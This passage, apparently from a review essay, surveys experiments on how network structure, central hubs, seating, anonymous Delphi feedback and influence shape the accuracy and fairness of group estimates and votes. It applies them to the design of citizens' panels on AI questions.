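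The study's supplement gives errors in standard deviations of the independent answers to each question, so that sweets and calories can be compared.

| Groups | Error of the group's average, first answer | Error of the group's average, third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four links each (13 groups) | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| No contact (8 groups) | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Star, hub pulling towards the truth (12 groups) | 0.56 | 0.32 |
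| Star, hub pulling away from the truth (13 groups) | 0.84 | 1.01 |

A hub pulls towards the truth if its first answer lies on the same side of the group's average as the correct answer. Most star groups appear in both rows because their hub pulled towards the truth on some questions and away from it on others.

The decentralized groups became more accurate in 12 of 13 cases, while the change in the controls was not statistically significant. The spread of answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55 within the decentralized groups, but only from 0.97 to 0.95 in the controls. Lorenz and colleagues had seen estimates converge without a corresponding gain in accuracy. Here the average improved a little as the estimates converged, so convergence alone doesn't make a crowd's judgement worse.

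The supplement's group-by-group figures support a milder reading of the star results than the warning against hubs they are often taken to be. The hub pulled towards the truth in 30 of the 57 tasks and away from it in 27, about the split expected by chance. Across all 57 tasks, the error of the average fell by about 0.05, compared with about 0.07 in the decentralized groups. The big difference was in variability. Individual star groups ranged from an average improvement of 0.31 to an average worsening of 0.22, while the decentralized groups ranged from an improvement of 0.16 to a worsening of 0.03. That range matters to an organiser who can run only one panel, because the result then depends on a single hub.

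The hubs' own average error fell from 0.98 to 0.78, because each saw a summary of 39 independent answers. The figures exclude two other star tasks because the hub failed to answer in one of the first two rounds, which left the other 39 people with nothing to look at.

### Why equal links helped

The average estimate in the decentralized groups moved because less accurate people revised more. If everyone had been equally open to influence, it would have stayed the same. Among people equally far from their neighbours' average, those with larger errors tended to make larger revisions (a correlation of 0.25). The correlation was 0.13 in the first revision and 0.37 in the second.

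Suppose Ana and Ben both estimate the number of sweets in a jar, and each sees that their neighbours' average is 200 away from their own guess. Ben counted a layer and multiplied, while Ana picked a number that felt right. If Ben moves a little and Ana moves a lot, the group's estimate moves towards Ben's. People who have some reason to keep their estimates therefore have more weight in the influence network, even though the communication network has a centralization of 0.

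The effect requires people to have at least a vague sense of when they know something, but it doesn't require some people to be consistently better estimators than others. Accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on another, with average correlations of 0.04 for counts and 0.03 for percentages. In this experiment, an organiser couldn't have made the star network accurate by choosing the best estimator from an earlier question as its hub.

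The software may also have helped by showing people the mean of their neighbours' guesses. On questions about counts, a few high guesses usually pull the mean above the median. In the decentralized groups, following the mean moved the median towards the truth in 21 of the 24 count tasks, but in only 18 of the 35 percentage tasks. However, the error of the mean fell more for percentages than for counts, by about 0.10 compared with 0.04.

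### The shape of the first guesses

The 2022 reanalysis by Almaatouq and colleagues challenges the idea that decentralized influence is generally better. It pools four sets of experiments, including those of Lorenz and colleagues and of Becker, Brackbill and Centola, for a total of 2,885 people in 99 groups, 54 tasks and 687 group estimates. For each task, the researchers scored how much better a skewed (log-normal) curve fitted the first guesses than a symmetrical bell curve did. The score, $R$, runs from 0 (clearly a bell curve) to 1 (clearly skewed).

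Decentralized influence gave the smaller error when $R$ was below 0.5, and centralized influence did when $R$ was above 0.5. First guesses were skewed in most of the tasks. These results agree with the mathematical argument that a randomly chosen hub can protect a group from a few absurdly high guesses.

This result, however, depends heavily on how Almaatouq and colleagues define "centralized". They classify every group average from before interaction as decentralized and every average from after interaction as centralized, since talkative, persuasive or stubborn people may gain influence once people can respond to one another. That is a reasonable assumption about influence networks, but it puts a star, an open chat and a network with four links per person in the same category. The data therefore compare interaction with no interaction. They show that the shape of the distribution of first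 guesses affects whether exchange helps, but they are much weaker evidence on whether an organiser should choose a star or a ring.

The star networks in the 2017 experiment are the only highly centralized networks in the pool, and they show no obvious sign of the predicted pattern. The person at the hub pulled the group towards the truth in 11 of 23 count tasks, where guesses are typically skewed, and in 19 of 34 percentage tasks. These are far too few tasks to settle the question.

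One of the two statistical tests counts only how often the average improved, not by how much, so it can miss the rare large losses that a random hub causes. The reversal also appears in the second test, which uses the size of the error, standardised within each task, so the result doesn't depend entirely on counting improvements.

Centola, in a review from the same year, still calls centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. The two positions are largely compatible, because centralization determines how far one person's guess can move the result, while the distribution of first guesses affects whether that person is likely to move it toward the truth. $R$ is one of the few quantities in this literature that a working panel could use, because an organiser can calculate it from private first answers without knowing the truth.

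### Three minutes of chat

Participants in these networks mostly exchanged numbers, while people on real panels talk. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker and colleagues compared the two by putting 4,000 people into groups of 20 and giving each group one question. In half of the groups, people answered, talked in a chatroom for three minutes, and then gave a final answer. In the other half, people saw a list of everyone's numbers and revised their own answers four times without talking.

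Neither format had a clear overall effect. The group average improved in 54 percent of the discussion groups and 45 percent of the numeric groups, and neither figure differs reliably from the 50 percent expected by chance. This counts against the claim that exchanging numbers over equal links reliably helps. Becker and colleagues found that numeric groups still improved when their accurate members revised less, and got worse when those members revised more. The mechanism from 2017 therefore seems to be real, though not always present.

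The effect of discussion depended on the share of people whose first guess was on the same side of the group's average as the true answer. For example, if five people guess 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90, their average is 46. If the true answer is 35, three of the five guesses are on the same side of the average as the truth, so the share is 60 percent. If a random member then dominates the discussion, there is a 60 percent chance that they will pull the group in the right direction.

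When more than half of a group's members were on the right side, discussion improved the average in 69 percent of groups, compared with 40 percent when fewer than half were. In the numeric groups, this share made little difference. Discussion therefore looks better than numeric exchange on some questions and worse on others, although the head-to-head comparisons in the new data were not statistically clear. In the earlier experiments, the questions put a majority on the right side in 63 percent of trials and on the wrong side in 29 percent. Becker and colleagues chose questions for their new experiment that split almost evenly. Discussion did about as well as in the earlier trials, where it improved the average 55 percent of the time, but numeric exchange fell from 61 percent to 45. The change of questions probably doesn't explain that fall, since the share on the right side mattered so little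 in numeric groups.

They also counted chat messages. Groups were significantly more likely to improve when their most talkative member's first guess was on the same side of the average as the correct answer. Yet talkative people were no more accurate than quiet ones (the correlation was 0.05). A count of messages is a crude measure of influence, and some talkative people no doubt gave good reasons. But if reasons had been the main influence, one would expect accurate people to have talked more, and they didn't. This is the experiment's most worrying finding for an organiser, because some people will talk more than others whether or not the question has a correct answer.

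Becker and colleagues suggest putting people in small groups with overlapping membership, so that information can spread between groups but no one person can dominate the panel. Navajas, Niella and colleagues tried a simpler version with separate groups in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018). A live audience of 5,180 people first answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, on their own. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of as few as four group answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers.

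This fits the arithmetic of influence quite well. A domineering person in one group of five can spoil only that group's answer, and because the groups don't hear one another, their errors stay partly independent. This arrangement is also the closest to the table discussions of a citizens' panel. A panel that moves from its tables to a long plenary session loses some of that independence.

### Choosing whom to follow

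Organisers can let participants choose their own links. In *The Wisdom of the Network*, Almaatouq and colleagues let people choose up to three others to follow, and these groups did better than fixed networks. Each player saw either clear or messy scatter plots for a block of ten rounds, and then the researchers reshuffled who saw which. The advantage grew as people learned whom to follow. In the last five rounds of each block, group error was 40 percent lower than in fixed networks. Over those rounds, the whole-group average in groups that chose their links also had 21 percent less error than the best individual in groups whose members worked alone.

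A second experiment, with 702 people, varied the feedback. Groups that saw everyone's scores had 16 percent less error than groups whose members saw only their own scores. People who saw no scores could still change their links, but they didn't get better at the task over time.

The design made track records unusually informative. A player with clear plots in round three still had clear plots in round eight, so it made sense to copy the recent winner. With the photographs of sweets and crowds, past accuracy predicted almost nothing, so people who copied the recent winner would have followed someone who had merely been lucky. On a panel about chatbots, track records are probably less informative than in this design but more informative than with the photographs. The locksmith is worth following on locks, but her being right about burglars is no reason to defer to her on medical advice.

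### Better-informed members, worse averages

Most of this research scores the group's average. A panel may care more about what each member believes afterwards, and the two can move in opposite directions. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, stresses that the error of the average is a different quantity from the average error, and Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, work out how they relate. If $x_i$ is person $i$'s estimate, $\bar{x}$ the group's average and $\theta$ the truth, then

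$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 \;=\; (\bar{x}-\theta)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the individuals. The first term on the right is the squared error of the group's average, and the second is the spread of the estimates. If the estimates converge, the spread falls, and individual error falls too unless the squared error of the group's average rises by at least as much.

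For the five guesses, with the truth at 35, individual error is 705, of which 121 comes from the group's average and 584 from the spread. If the five converge in a star whose hub started at 50, they settle at 47.5. The error of the average rises from 121 to about 156, so by the measure used in studies of crowds, the group did worse. But individual error falls from 705 to about 156, because the members now all give the same answer. Convergence leaves the members worse informed on average only when the hub is badly mistaken. With the person at 90 as hub, the group settles at 62.5 and individual error rises to about 756.

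Pilgrim and Becker checked this against six published datasets containing 2,236 trials of numeric exchange, online chat and face-to-face discussion. Opinions moved closer together in 90 percent of the trials and further apart in 9 percent. Among people who changed their answer, more improved than got worse, even in most groups whose average had become less accurate. In star networks whose average got worse, however, people who revised were about as likely to improve as to get worse.

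Pilgrim and Becker found that even the most accurate quarter of people were likely to benefit from listening to novices. They sorted people by their accuracy on other questions, so that a single lucky first guess wouldn't count as expertise. The sorting was coarse, and a true expert might be much more accurate than the rest of that quarter. In theory, even an expert gains by giving the group a little weight, provided that she doesn't badly underrate her own knowledge.

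### A hub with no estimate of its own

*Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of 18 people guessed whether a hidden state was White or Blue. Each person received a private signal that was correct 70 percent of the time. They guessed, saw the guesses of the people they were linked to, and guessed again until nobody had changed their guess for three rounds. The seven networks tested ranged from one in which everybody saw everybody to several in which a single person was linked to everyone else.

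A central person should make it easy for the group to adopt the majority signal. In round one, everyone reveals their signal through their guess. In round two, the central person, having seen all the others' guesses, switches to the majority. In round three, everyone copies the central person. In practice, the central people kept their own first guess too often, and the others copied them too rarely. When correct signals only slightly outnumbered wrong ones, networks with a central person did about as well as the fully connected one. But their results did not improve as correct signals became more common, so groups often answered wrongly even when a large majority of members had been given the right answer.

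Networks built from one or two tightly knit clusters did as well as the fully connected network when most signals were right, but often failed when the signals were close to a tie. The DeGroot model does not fit these results well, and Agranov and colleagues found that giving extra weight to people's own views did not solve the problem.

They then tested a change to a network in which nine people had links only to a central person, who also belonged to a tightly knit group of nine. They gave the central person no signal and told everyone so, and performance improved significantly. In the original sessions, some central people had started out in the minority and stuck to their guess. Removing the signal eliminated over 70 percent of the resulting errors. Other participants also copied the central person more, presumably because they now had reason to believe that the person was reporting the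 group's information.

This result complicates the case against star networks. The hubs in the 2017 experiment harmed their groups by passing on their own guesses, and a hub with no guess of its own avoids that harm. A facilitator who declares no position somewhat resembles such a hub. But summarising an argument is far harder than reporting the majority of 17 coloured guesses, and a facilitator on a values panel has to choose what to include.

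Incentives also affect how much people share. In *Strategic Information Transmission in a Social Network*, Patacchini, Pin and Rotesi (2017) had high-school students compete while sharing scattered pieces of information through a phone app. The students could not verify what others sent. They cooperated a good deal, especially with classmates, but the most central person reduced the pooling of information. A central panelist who wants a particular outcome would be similarly tempted to withhold information.

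### The factual parts of a value question

Some of the facts behind the lock question are on record, such as how often burglars pick locks. The organiser can tell the panel those facts, and no arrangement of links will do better. The experiments are more useful for quantities that nobody knows, such as how many extra break-ins would follow if chatbots explained lock-picking to anyone who asked. Guesses at that number would probably be heavily skewed, with many near zero and a few in the tens of thousands, so the panel's average would depend on those few. If panel members first answered privately, the organiser could see the skew before anyone had spoken.

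On such a question, the individual results arguably matter more than the group's average, because panelists go on to vote or argue about policy using their own beliefs. The findings of Pilgrim and Becker are therefore encouraging, since they suggest that exchanging estimates usually leaves people better informed even when the average drifts.

It is less certain that accurate panelists would be the ones who hold firm. The experimenters paid participants for accuracy, and few people have strong feelings about how many sweets are in a jar. The two panelists whose homes were burgled may hold firm on the number of break-ins because the subject is painful, whether or not they know anything about the total. If conviction makes people stubborn about facts, equal links will give extra influence to the most committed members instead of the best informed.

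In *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (2019), summarised by Bownds (2019), Becker, Porter and Centola report two web experiments. Participants answered factual questions that tend to provoke partisan bias, then saw estimates from peers in a politically homogeneous network. Their answers became more accurate and the gap between the parties narrowed, although such groups might be expected to reinforce their bias. The participants exchanged only numbers, however, and like-minded people who can also share stories and grievances might behave differently.

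A panelist's view on a factual question is also hard to separate from her view on the policy. Someone who wants the chatbot to refuse has a motive to give a high estimate of break-ins, particularly if she expects the others to average it in. Asking for the estimate before revealing the policy question would weaken that motive. It would also let the organiser keep the two sets of answers apart, which matters because exchanging answers can narrow the spread of both. When the spread of guesses about sweets fell from 0.96 to 0.55, most of the reduction was in error. If forty people's ratings of how cautious a chatbot should be converged by the same amount after they saw their neighbours' averages twice and exchanged no arguments, there would be no correct answer to show whether anyone had learned anything.

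## Experiments in which groups must agree on a preference

In the experiments where people guessed about sweets and borders, everyone wanted the correct answer. Several other experiments are closer to a panel on values. They pay some participants more for one outcome and others more for another, so people disagree and neither outcome is correct. Capture is unusually easy to see in these games because the experimenters know how many people preferred each outcome at the start.

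### Thirty-six students and two colours

In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (2009), Kearns, Judd and colleagues seated 36 University of Pennsylvania students at separate workstations for 81 one-minute games. Each student chose red or blue and could switch at any time. The students earned money only if all 36 showed the same colour before the minute ran out. Some earned more for agreement on red and others for agreement on blue, typically $1.25 for their preferred colour and $0.75 for the other, though some games paid $1.50 and $0.50.

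The students couldn't talk. Each saw the current colours of the people they were linked to, and how many other links each of those people had. A progress bar showed roughly how much the group agreed, but not which colour was ahead. Every network had about 101 links, so only the arrangement of the links varied.

In 27 of the games, a minority of 6, 9 or 14 students preferred one colour and held the positions with the most links. The group reached agreement in 24 of these games, every time on the minority's colour. Six students could therefore get thirty others to agree on the colour that paid those thirty less.

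In the other 54 games, two camps of 18 wanted opposite colours, and they agreed in 31. They agreed in 14 of the 18 games where most links ran between the camps, and in 17 of the 36 where links were balanced or ran mostly within camps. Kearns and colleagues suggest that students who could see the opposition tried their less profitable colour earlier. Strength of preference mattered too. Across all the networks, groups agreed in 22 of 27 games when only one side had the wider pay gap, 18 times on that side's colour, and in 14 of 27 when both sides had it.

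### How the minority won

In the first seconds, most students chose the colour that paid them more, so the majority's colour led. The minority's colour then took the lead as members of the majority switched to match the colours they saw around them.

For example, suppose that in a network of nine people, three prefer red and are linked to everybody. The other six prefer blue, and each is linked to those three and to one other member of the six. When all nine show their preferred colour, blue leads by six to three. But each of the six sees three reds and one blue, while each of the three sees six blues and two reds. The other side's colour therefore appears to be ahead to everyone, which gives both sides a reason to give in.

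Kearns and colleagues could roughly reproduce the timing of their games with simulated players who follow a simple rule. The probability of choosing a colour $c$ is proportional to its payoff, $w(c)$, times the share of neighbours showing it, $f(c)$:

$$P(c) \propto w(c)\,f(c)$$

With payoffs of $1.25 and $0.75, each of the nine people in the network has a 64 percent chance of switching sides at the next step. Six people might switch to red and only three might switch to blue, so red's expected support rises from three to about five. The majority's size is a disadvantage here because it has more members who see the well-connected minority.

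Real students probably gave well-connected players a further advantage. In a survey afterwards, 27 of the 36 mentioned following well-connected neighbours or holding out longer when they had many links themselves. Students who stuck to their own colour against the local majority in the first nine seconds also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.55). But no student held out every time, and the highest earner accepted the less profitable colour in 27 of the 55 games that ended in agreement.

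The software assigned the students new random positions for every game, so a student could be central in one game and marginal in the next. Their total earnings varied no more than this random assignment would produce. The winning side's success comes close to directly demonstrating capture, because that side had neither a majority nor reasons in its favour.

### How far the colour games carry over

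The payment rule strongly rewards yielding. A student who prefers blue gives up 50 cents by accepting red, but forgoes 75 cents if her resistance prevents agreement. A panelist who thinks chatbots should refuse to explain lock-picking gains nothing comparable from a unanimous vote to explain it. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that most real decisions require less than unanimity. They expected most of their findings to hold under a weaker requirement but did not test this.

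The 36 students also came from a single course on network science and played all 81 games in one session. There were no games in which a minority of the same size held ordinary positions, so the size of the positional advantage is uncertain. But it seems unlikely that an outnumbered side would win 24 games out of 24 without some advantage from position.

The students also could not give reasons, and there are no good reasons for preferring red. Later versions of the game let people send messages. Messages to the whole network helped human groups agree, while messages to neighbours alone helped little or not at all, according to the summary in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026).

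Jones and colleagues also had AI models play, in groups of 36 built from six openly available language models. The five best-connected players preferred red and the rest preferred blue. The groups agreed in 26 of 180 games, always on the majority's colour, which is the reverse of the human result. This is weak evidence about AI in general, because the minority was slightly smaller than any in the student games and the models were well behind the current best. But it is a good reason not to test a panel's design on simulated members and assume that people would behave the same way.

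Well-connected positions did help AI agents that could not change their choice. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulated such agents trying to overturn an established convention. They generally needed the smallest group when they held the best-connected positions and the largest when they held the worst-connected ones. In some conditions, however, the convention fell only when at least 95 percent of the population was committed to the alternative.

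### A tilted vote with equal links

An organiser could have spotted the minority's advantage in the student games by counting links. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) describes an advantage that such a count would miss. In electoral gerrymandering, districts are drawn so that a party wins more seats than its share of the vote would suggest. Information gerrymandering gives a party a similar advantage through the pattern of who sees whose voting intentions.

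Suppose twelve panelists are split evenly between explaining lock-picking and refusing, and a side needs 60 percent of the votes to win. Each panelist sees the voting intentions of three others, and three others see theirs. The organiser arranges the views as follows:

| Panelists | Intentions each one sees | Side that seems to be winning |
|---|---|---|
| All six who prefer explaining | 2 explain, 1 refuse | Explain |
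| Three who prefer refusing | 2 explain, 1 refuse | Explain |
| Three who prefer refusing | 3 refuse | Refuse |

If all three panelists in the middle row give in, explaining wins nine to three. Even if each has only a 50 percent chance of giving in, the expected vote for explaining is 7.5 out of 12, or 62.5 percent.

Each side's intentions fill 18 of the 36 places in these views. Twelve of the places for explaining are in the views of the six people who already prefer it, which keeps them on that side, and the other six outnumber refusal in the views of three opponents. Nine of the places for refusing are in the views of three people who already agree with one another, and the other nine are spread so thinly that nobody else sees a majority for refusing. In an article for general readers, Stewart and Plotkin write that the advantage goes to the side that avoids splitting its influence and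 leaving its members open to persuasion. Freeman's centralization, calculated from numbers of links, is 0 throughout.

Stewart and colleagues measure the tilt by giving each person $i$ a score based on $\Delta_i$, the share of the people they see who belong to their own side:

$$a_i = \begin{cases} \Delta_i & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \\ -(1-\Delta_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The influence gap is the difference between the two sides' average scores. In the example, the averages are 0.67 and 0.17, so the gap is 0.5.

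The researchers recruited 2,520 people online and created a gap of the same size in games with 24 players, twelve on each side. Players earned $2 if their own side reached 60 percent of the vote, 50 cents if the other side did, and nothing in a deadlock. For four minutes, each player could change their vote while watching a continuously updated poll of six players. The MIT News article *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters* reports that about half of the players voted for the other side when the poll showed it winning.

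| Arrangement | Mean vote share (favoured side, if any) | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Every poll balanced, three from each side | 48% | 55% |
| Polls arranged to favour one side | 57% | 45% |
| Both sides see mostly their own members | 51% | 15% |
| Six bots placed to favour one side | 53% | 18% |
| Bots placed equally for both sides | 50% | 0% |

The favoured side gained about seven percentage points over an even split of the vote and won significantly more often than its opponents. This effect was moderate compared with the student games, where the minority won every game, but it required no extra links. The bots, which always voted for their own side, produced a smaller shift in votes and no statistically significant advantage in wins.

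Seating can have the same effect. Suppose twenty panelists, split evenly between explaining and refusing, sit at four tables of five. If three tables each have three people for explaining and two for refusing, the fourth has one for explaining and four for refusing. If each table then reports its majority view, explaining wins three tables to one. An organiser could produce this arrangement by accident. Stewart and colleagues found significant gaps in six of eight European legislative chambers when they mapped which members sponsored bills together, but the maps don't show that the gaps changed any votes.

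### One member who cares more than the rest

On many AI questions, a panel consists of a few people with strong views and others who have hardly thought about the matter, rather than two committed camps. In *Local majority-with-inertia rule can explain global consensus dynamics*, Gaisbauer, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese (2022) studied this situation with 342 groups of seven. Everyone earned a bonus for agreeing quickly on blue or yellow. In some groups, one member secretly stood to earn an extra 50 cents for a particular colour. Of the groups that agreed, 73 percent chose that member's colour, and the member's position in the network had no detectable effect.

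The six indifferent members mostly followed the majority they could see and otherwise kept their previous choice. A rule of that kind predicted about three-quarters of their choices. A single person who holds out can sway such a group from almost any position. Because this influence comes from persistence rather than position, and the indifferent members lost nothing by yielding, it isn't quite capture. However, a campaigner on a panel could have the same effect on members who would have cared once they understood the question.

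The evidence is mixed on whether the better-connected member prevails when two members want opposite colours. Gaisbauer and colleagues found that the one with more links won 42 percent of the time. Giese, Gaisbauer and colleagues (2023), in *The role of position in consensus dynamics of polarizable networks*, ran 228 more groups of seven, in networks made of two clusters joined through one person. The better-connected member won 68 percent of the time in those networks. Across both studies, the better-connected member won 41 of 73 such games, or 56 percent, which is not reliably different from chance. Members of a group of seven can differ only slightly in their number of links, so these results don't contradict the student games with 36 players. They do suggest that position within a small discussion group matters less than who is in it.

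More links sped up agreement when at most one member had a preference, but Gaisbauer and colleagues found no such benefit when two members had conflicting preferences. Giese and colleagues found that direct contact between the opponents helped when they had equal numbers of links. When the opponents could not see each other, each tended to win over their own cluster, and the group stayed divided for longer.

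Jones and Christakis (2024), in *Bringing Leaders of Network Sub-Groups Closer Together Does Not Facilitate Consensus*, placed 3,456 people in 216 groups of 16, each with two opposed camps of eight. They labelled one random member of each camp as its leader and varied the number of network steps between the two leaders. This distance had no detectable effect on agreement, but the label did affect individuals. Among followers who saw three neighbours showing the other camp's colour, 57 percent showed it too if their leader was one of the three, compared with 45 percent if not. But leaders were more likely than others to show the other camp's colour when most of their neighbours did.

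In some of these groups, the software occasionally showed people the wrong colour for a neighbour. Without false signals, 24 of 72 groups agreed, compared with 9 of 72 when each link that didn't involve a leader had a 10 percent chance of showing the wrong colour. A panel that relies on summaries faces a similar risk if the summaries are wrong about who thinks what.

### Moral questions in groups of three

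All these preferences came from a payment of about a dollar, whereas *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) studied views that people already held. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and a TED conference in Vancouver, 3,870 people rated how acceptable certain actions were, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. One scenario concerned abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. In Buenos Aires, 34 to 56 percent of people, depending on the scenario, chose 0 or 10.

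Groups of three then discussed each scenario for up to two minutes. They wrote down a shared rating if they could agree on one and an X if they couldn't. The speakers told them that agreeing brought no advantage.

Groups with a wider range of views agreed less often. For a given range, groups with evenly spaced views agreed more often than lopsided ones. A group at 0, 5 and 10 was more likely to agree than one at 0, 9 and 10, even though two members of the second group already nearly agreed. Agreement was also more likely if the middle member was confident and the members at the extremes were not. Navajas and colleagues call these middle members "confident grays" and think they acted as mediators. The middle member's starting view carried the most weight, more than it would in a simple average or an average weighted by confidence. This roughly matches Goel and Lee's model, in which a group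 of three settles on the middle opinion.

The agreements came with changes in people's own opinions. When people in Buenos Aires rated the scenarios again in private, members at one extreme had moved in line with the starting view of the member at the other extreme, but only in groups that had agreed. These ratings came minutes later, so they don't show whether the changes lasted. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* (2025) also reports that private moral ratings varied less after a group discussion.

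After discussion, the average rating became more extreme in 41.1 percent of the debates and less extreme in 42.5 percent, although the moves towards the middle were larger. Lopsided groups help explain why some averages became more extreme. If three members start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3 but the middle member is at 9, so agreeing on a rating near 9 makes the group's average more extreme.

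The middle member's influence therefore depends partly on who else is in the group. Someone whose answer is 9 is the middle member in a group with 0 and 10, but an extreme one in a group with 0 and 5. An organiser who chose the groups could decide who got to mediate. Navajas and colleagues didn't vary confidence or the pattern of communication, so their evidence for the role of the confident middle member is correlational. It also comes from very short conversations among people who attend TED events.

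### When a panel need not agree

Much of the pressure in the colour games disappears if a panel can report a split, such as twelve members in favour of refusing and eight in favour of explaining. A holdout then doesn't harm the others, and a deadlock, which left Stewart's players unpaid, can be reported as a difference of opinion. In the model of Stewart and colleagues, a player who prefers deadlock to defeat votes for their own side whatever the poll shows, so rearranging the polls can influence only other players.

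The strongest evidence for capture thus comes from groups that needed to agree and saw only one another's votes. None of these experiments varied who heard whom while people argued about a moral question that mattered to them, so the student games don't show that six well-connected panelists could talk thirty others out of their convictions. But dropping the requirement to agree may not make a panelist's position in the network harmless, since the groups of three in Buenos Aires had no incentive to agree and their members still changed their minds.

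Unequal audiences can distort an ordinary majority vote as well. *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks* (Buechel and Mechtenberg, 2019) studied votes between two policies, one of which was correct. Everyone wanted the correct policy to win, but only some voters received information about which it was, and that information could be wrong. Before everyone voted or abstained, informed voters could recommend a policy to the people linked to them. If one informed voter has a much larger audience than the others, the audience does better to abstain, because following the recommendation would let one person's possibly mistaken information decide many votes. In the laboratory, uninformed voters abstained more often in such networks, but many still followed the recommendation, and the groups' decisions were slightly worse.

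The task in that experiment had a correct answer, so the result applies most directly to the factual beliefs behind a panelist's vote. A panelist with a large audience who wrongly believes that most burglars pick locks could affect a dozen votes on what the chatbot should do. A secret ballot at the end wouldn't correct the error, because by then the others would sincerely share the false belief.

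## What Delphi studies show about anonymous feedback

In a Delphi study, participants answer privately, and the organiser sends everyone the same anonymous summary before they answer again. Because participants don't hear each other directly, no single panelist can mislead a large audience. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes the classic procedure. For each question, the organiser sends the whole panel the median answer and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. Participants then reconsider, and those with unusual answers also write down their reasons, which the organiser circulates with the next set of statistics. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. The result is an average of the final answers, usually the median, so participants don't have to reach agreement.

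In network terms, a Delphi panel is a star with the organiser at the hub. Anonymity removes the influence of status, and talkative people gain no advantage because everyone submits one answer. If the lock panel used this method, the locksmith's answer would probably fall outside the middle half of the answers, so she would have to explain it, and all nineteen other panelists would see her point about burglars. But panelists inside the middle half never have to justify their answers, so someone who dislikes writing can avoid the task by moving their answer into that range.

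The organiser controls everything participants learn about one another. Suppose the five people who rated caution at 90, 20, 30, 40 and 50 each move halfway towards whatever median the organiser reports.

| Starting rating | After an honest report (40) | After a false report (70) | After the false report, then an honest one (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 65 | 80 | 67.5 |
| 20 | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| 30 | 35 | 50 | 52.5 |
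| 40 | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| 50 | 45 | 60 | 57.5 |
| Median | 40 | 55 | 55 |

When reports are honest, the organiser has no influence on the result, even though the communication network has a centralization of 1. One false report raises the median by 15 points, and a later honest report doesn't lower it again, because the people in this example don't remember their initial answers.

The honest column also shows that if a Delphi panel has an odd number of members, its median can't change when everyone moves towards the reported median and nobody crosses it. The median can therefore improve only if some members cross it or move away from it.

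### Dalkey's experiments at RAND

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that advised the US Air Force, developed Delphi in the early 1950s. An early use was to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce munitions output by a given amount, according to two of the researchers, quoted in Skulmoski, Hartman and Krahn (2007). Nobody could look up the answer, and RAND wanted to combine expert guesses without a committee.

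*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports the first large set of tests. In 1968, Dalkey and his colleagues gave groups of 11 to 30 students questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of ten thousand. After participants saw the median and quartiles, their answers moved closer together and the group's median usually became slightly more accurate. Individuals improved much more, mainly because the people with the most extreme guesses moved towards the middle. Pilgrim and Becker later found a similar difference between how much individuals and averages improved in other kinds of exchange.

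Two of the experiments compared Delphi with conversation. In the first, ten graduate students worked in two groups of five, answering ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. In discussion, the groups followed a careful procedure, listing what they knew and trying several ways of reaching an estimate. The questionnaire answers were still more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion answers on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

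In the second, 23 people answered twenty questions, saw the group's statistics and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time.

| Stage | Median more accurate | Unchanged | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After feedback | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After discussion | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Both stages together | 11 | 0 | 9 |

Feedback did slightly better than discussion, although twenty questions are too few to prove much. The median changed on twelve questions after feedback. With 23 people, the median is one person's answer, so it would have stayed the same if everyone had only moved towards it. Some people must have reconsidered their answers or guessed again.

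Dalkey also describes a stronger result from another researcher, Campbell, who had graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. Some groups used Delphi, and others worked however they liked. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indicators and the other groups on 2. All the groups then met to discuss a few of the indicators. Discussion made the Delphi groups' answers worse in 7 of 9 cases but improved the other groups' answers in 6 of 9. So the benefit of discussion may depend on what people have already exchanged.

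### Delphi against averages and discussion

Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), published by RAND itself, was one of the harshest attacks on the Delphi method. It called conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique" and recommended properly designed questionnaires instead. Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, dismissed the critique as vituperative, but O'Brien also concluded that the method's validity had still not been established after 25 years of use.

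By the time of Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, there was more to go on. They counted the studies that had compared Delphi with something else:

| Comparison | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averages of separate answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Studies have found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured methods. In one of these, the nominal group technique, people meet, write down ideas silently, present them in turn, discuss them and then vote in private. Because that method includes discussion, it is hard to credit Delphi's gains to the absence of conversation. Getting private answers first and giving everybody a turn may account for most of the gains. Counting how many studies favor each method also gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one.

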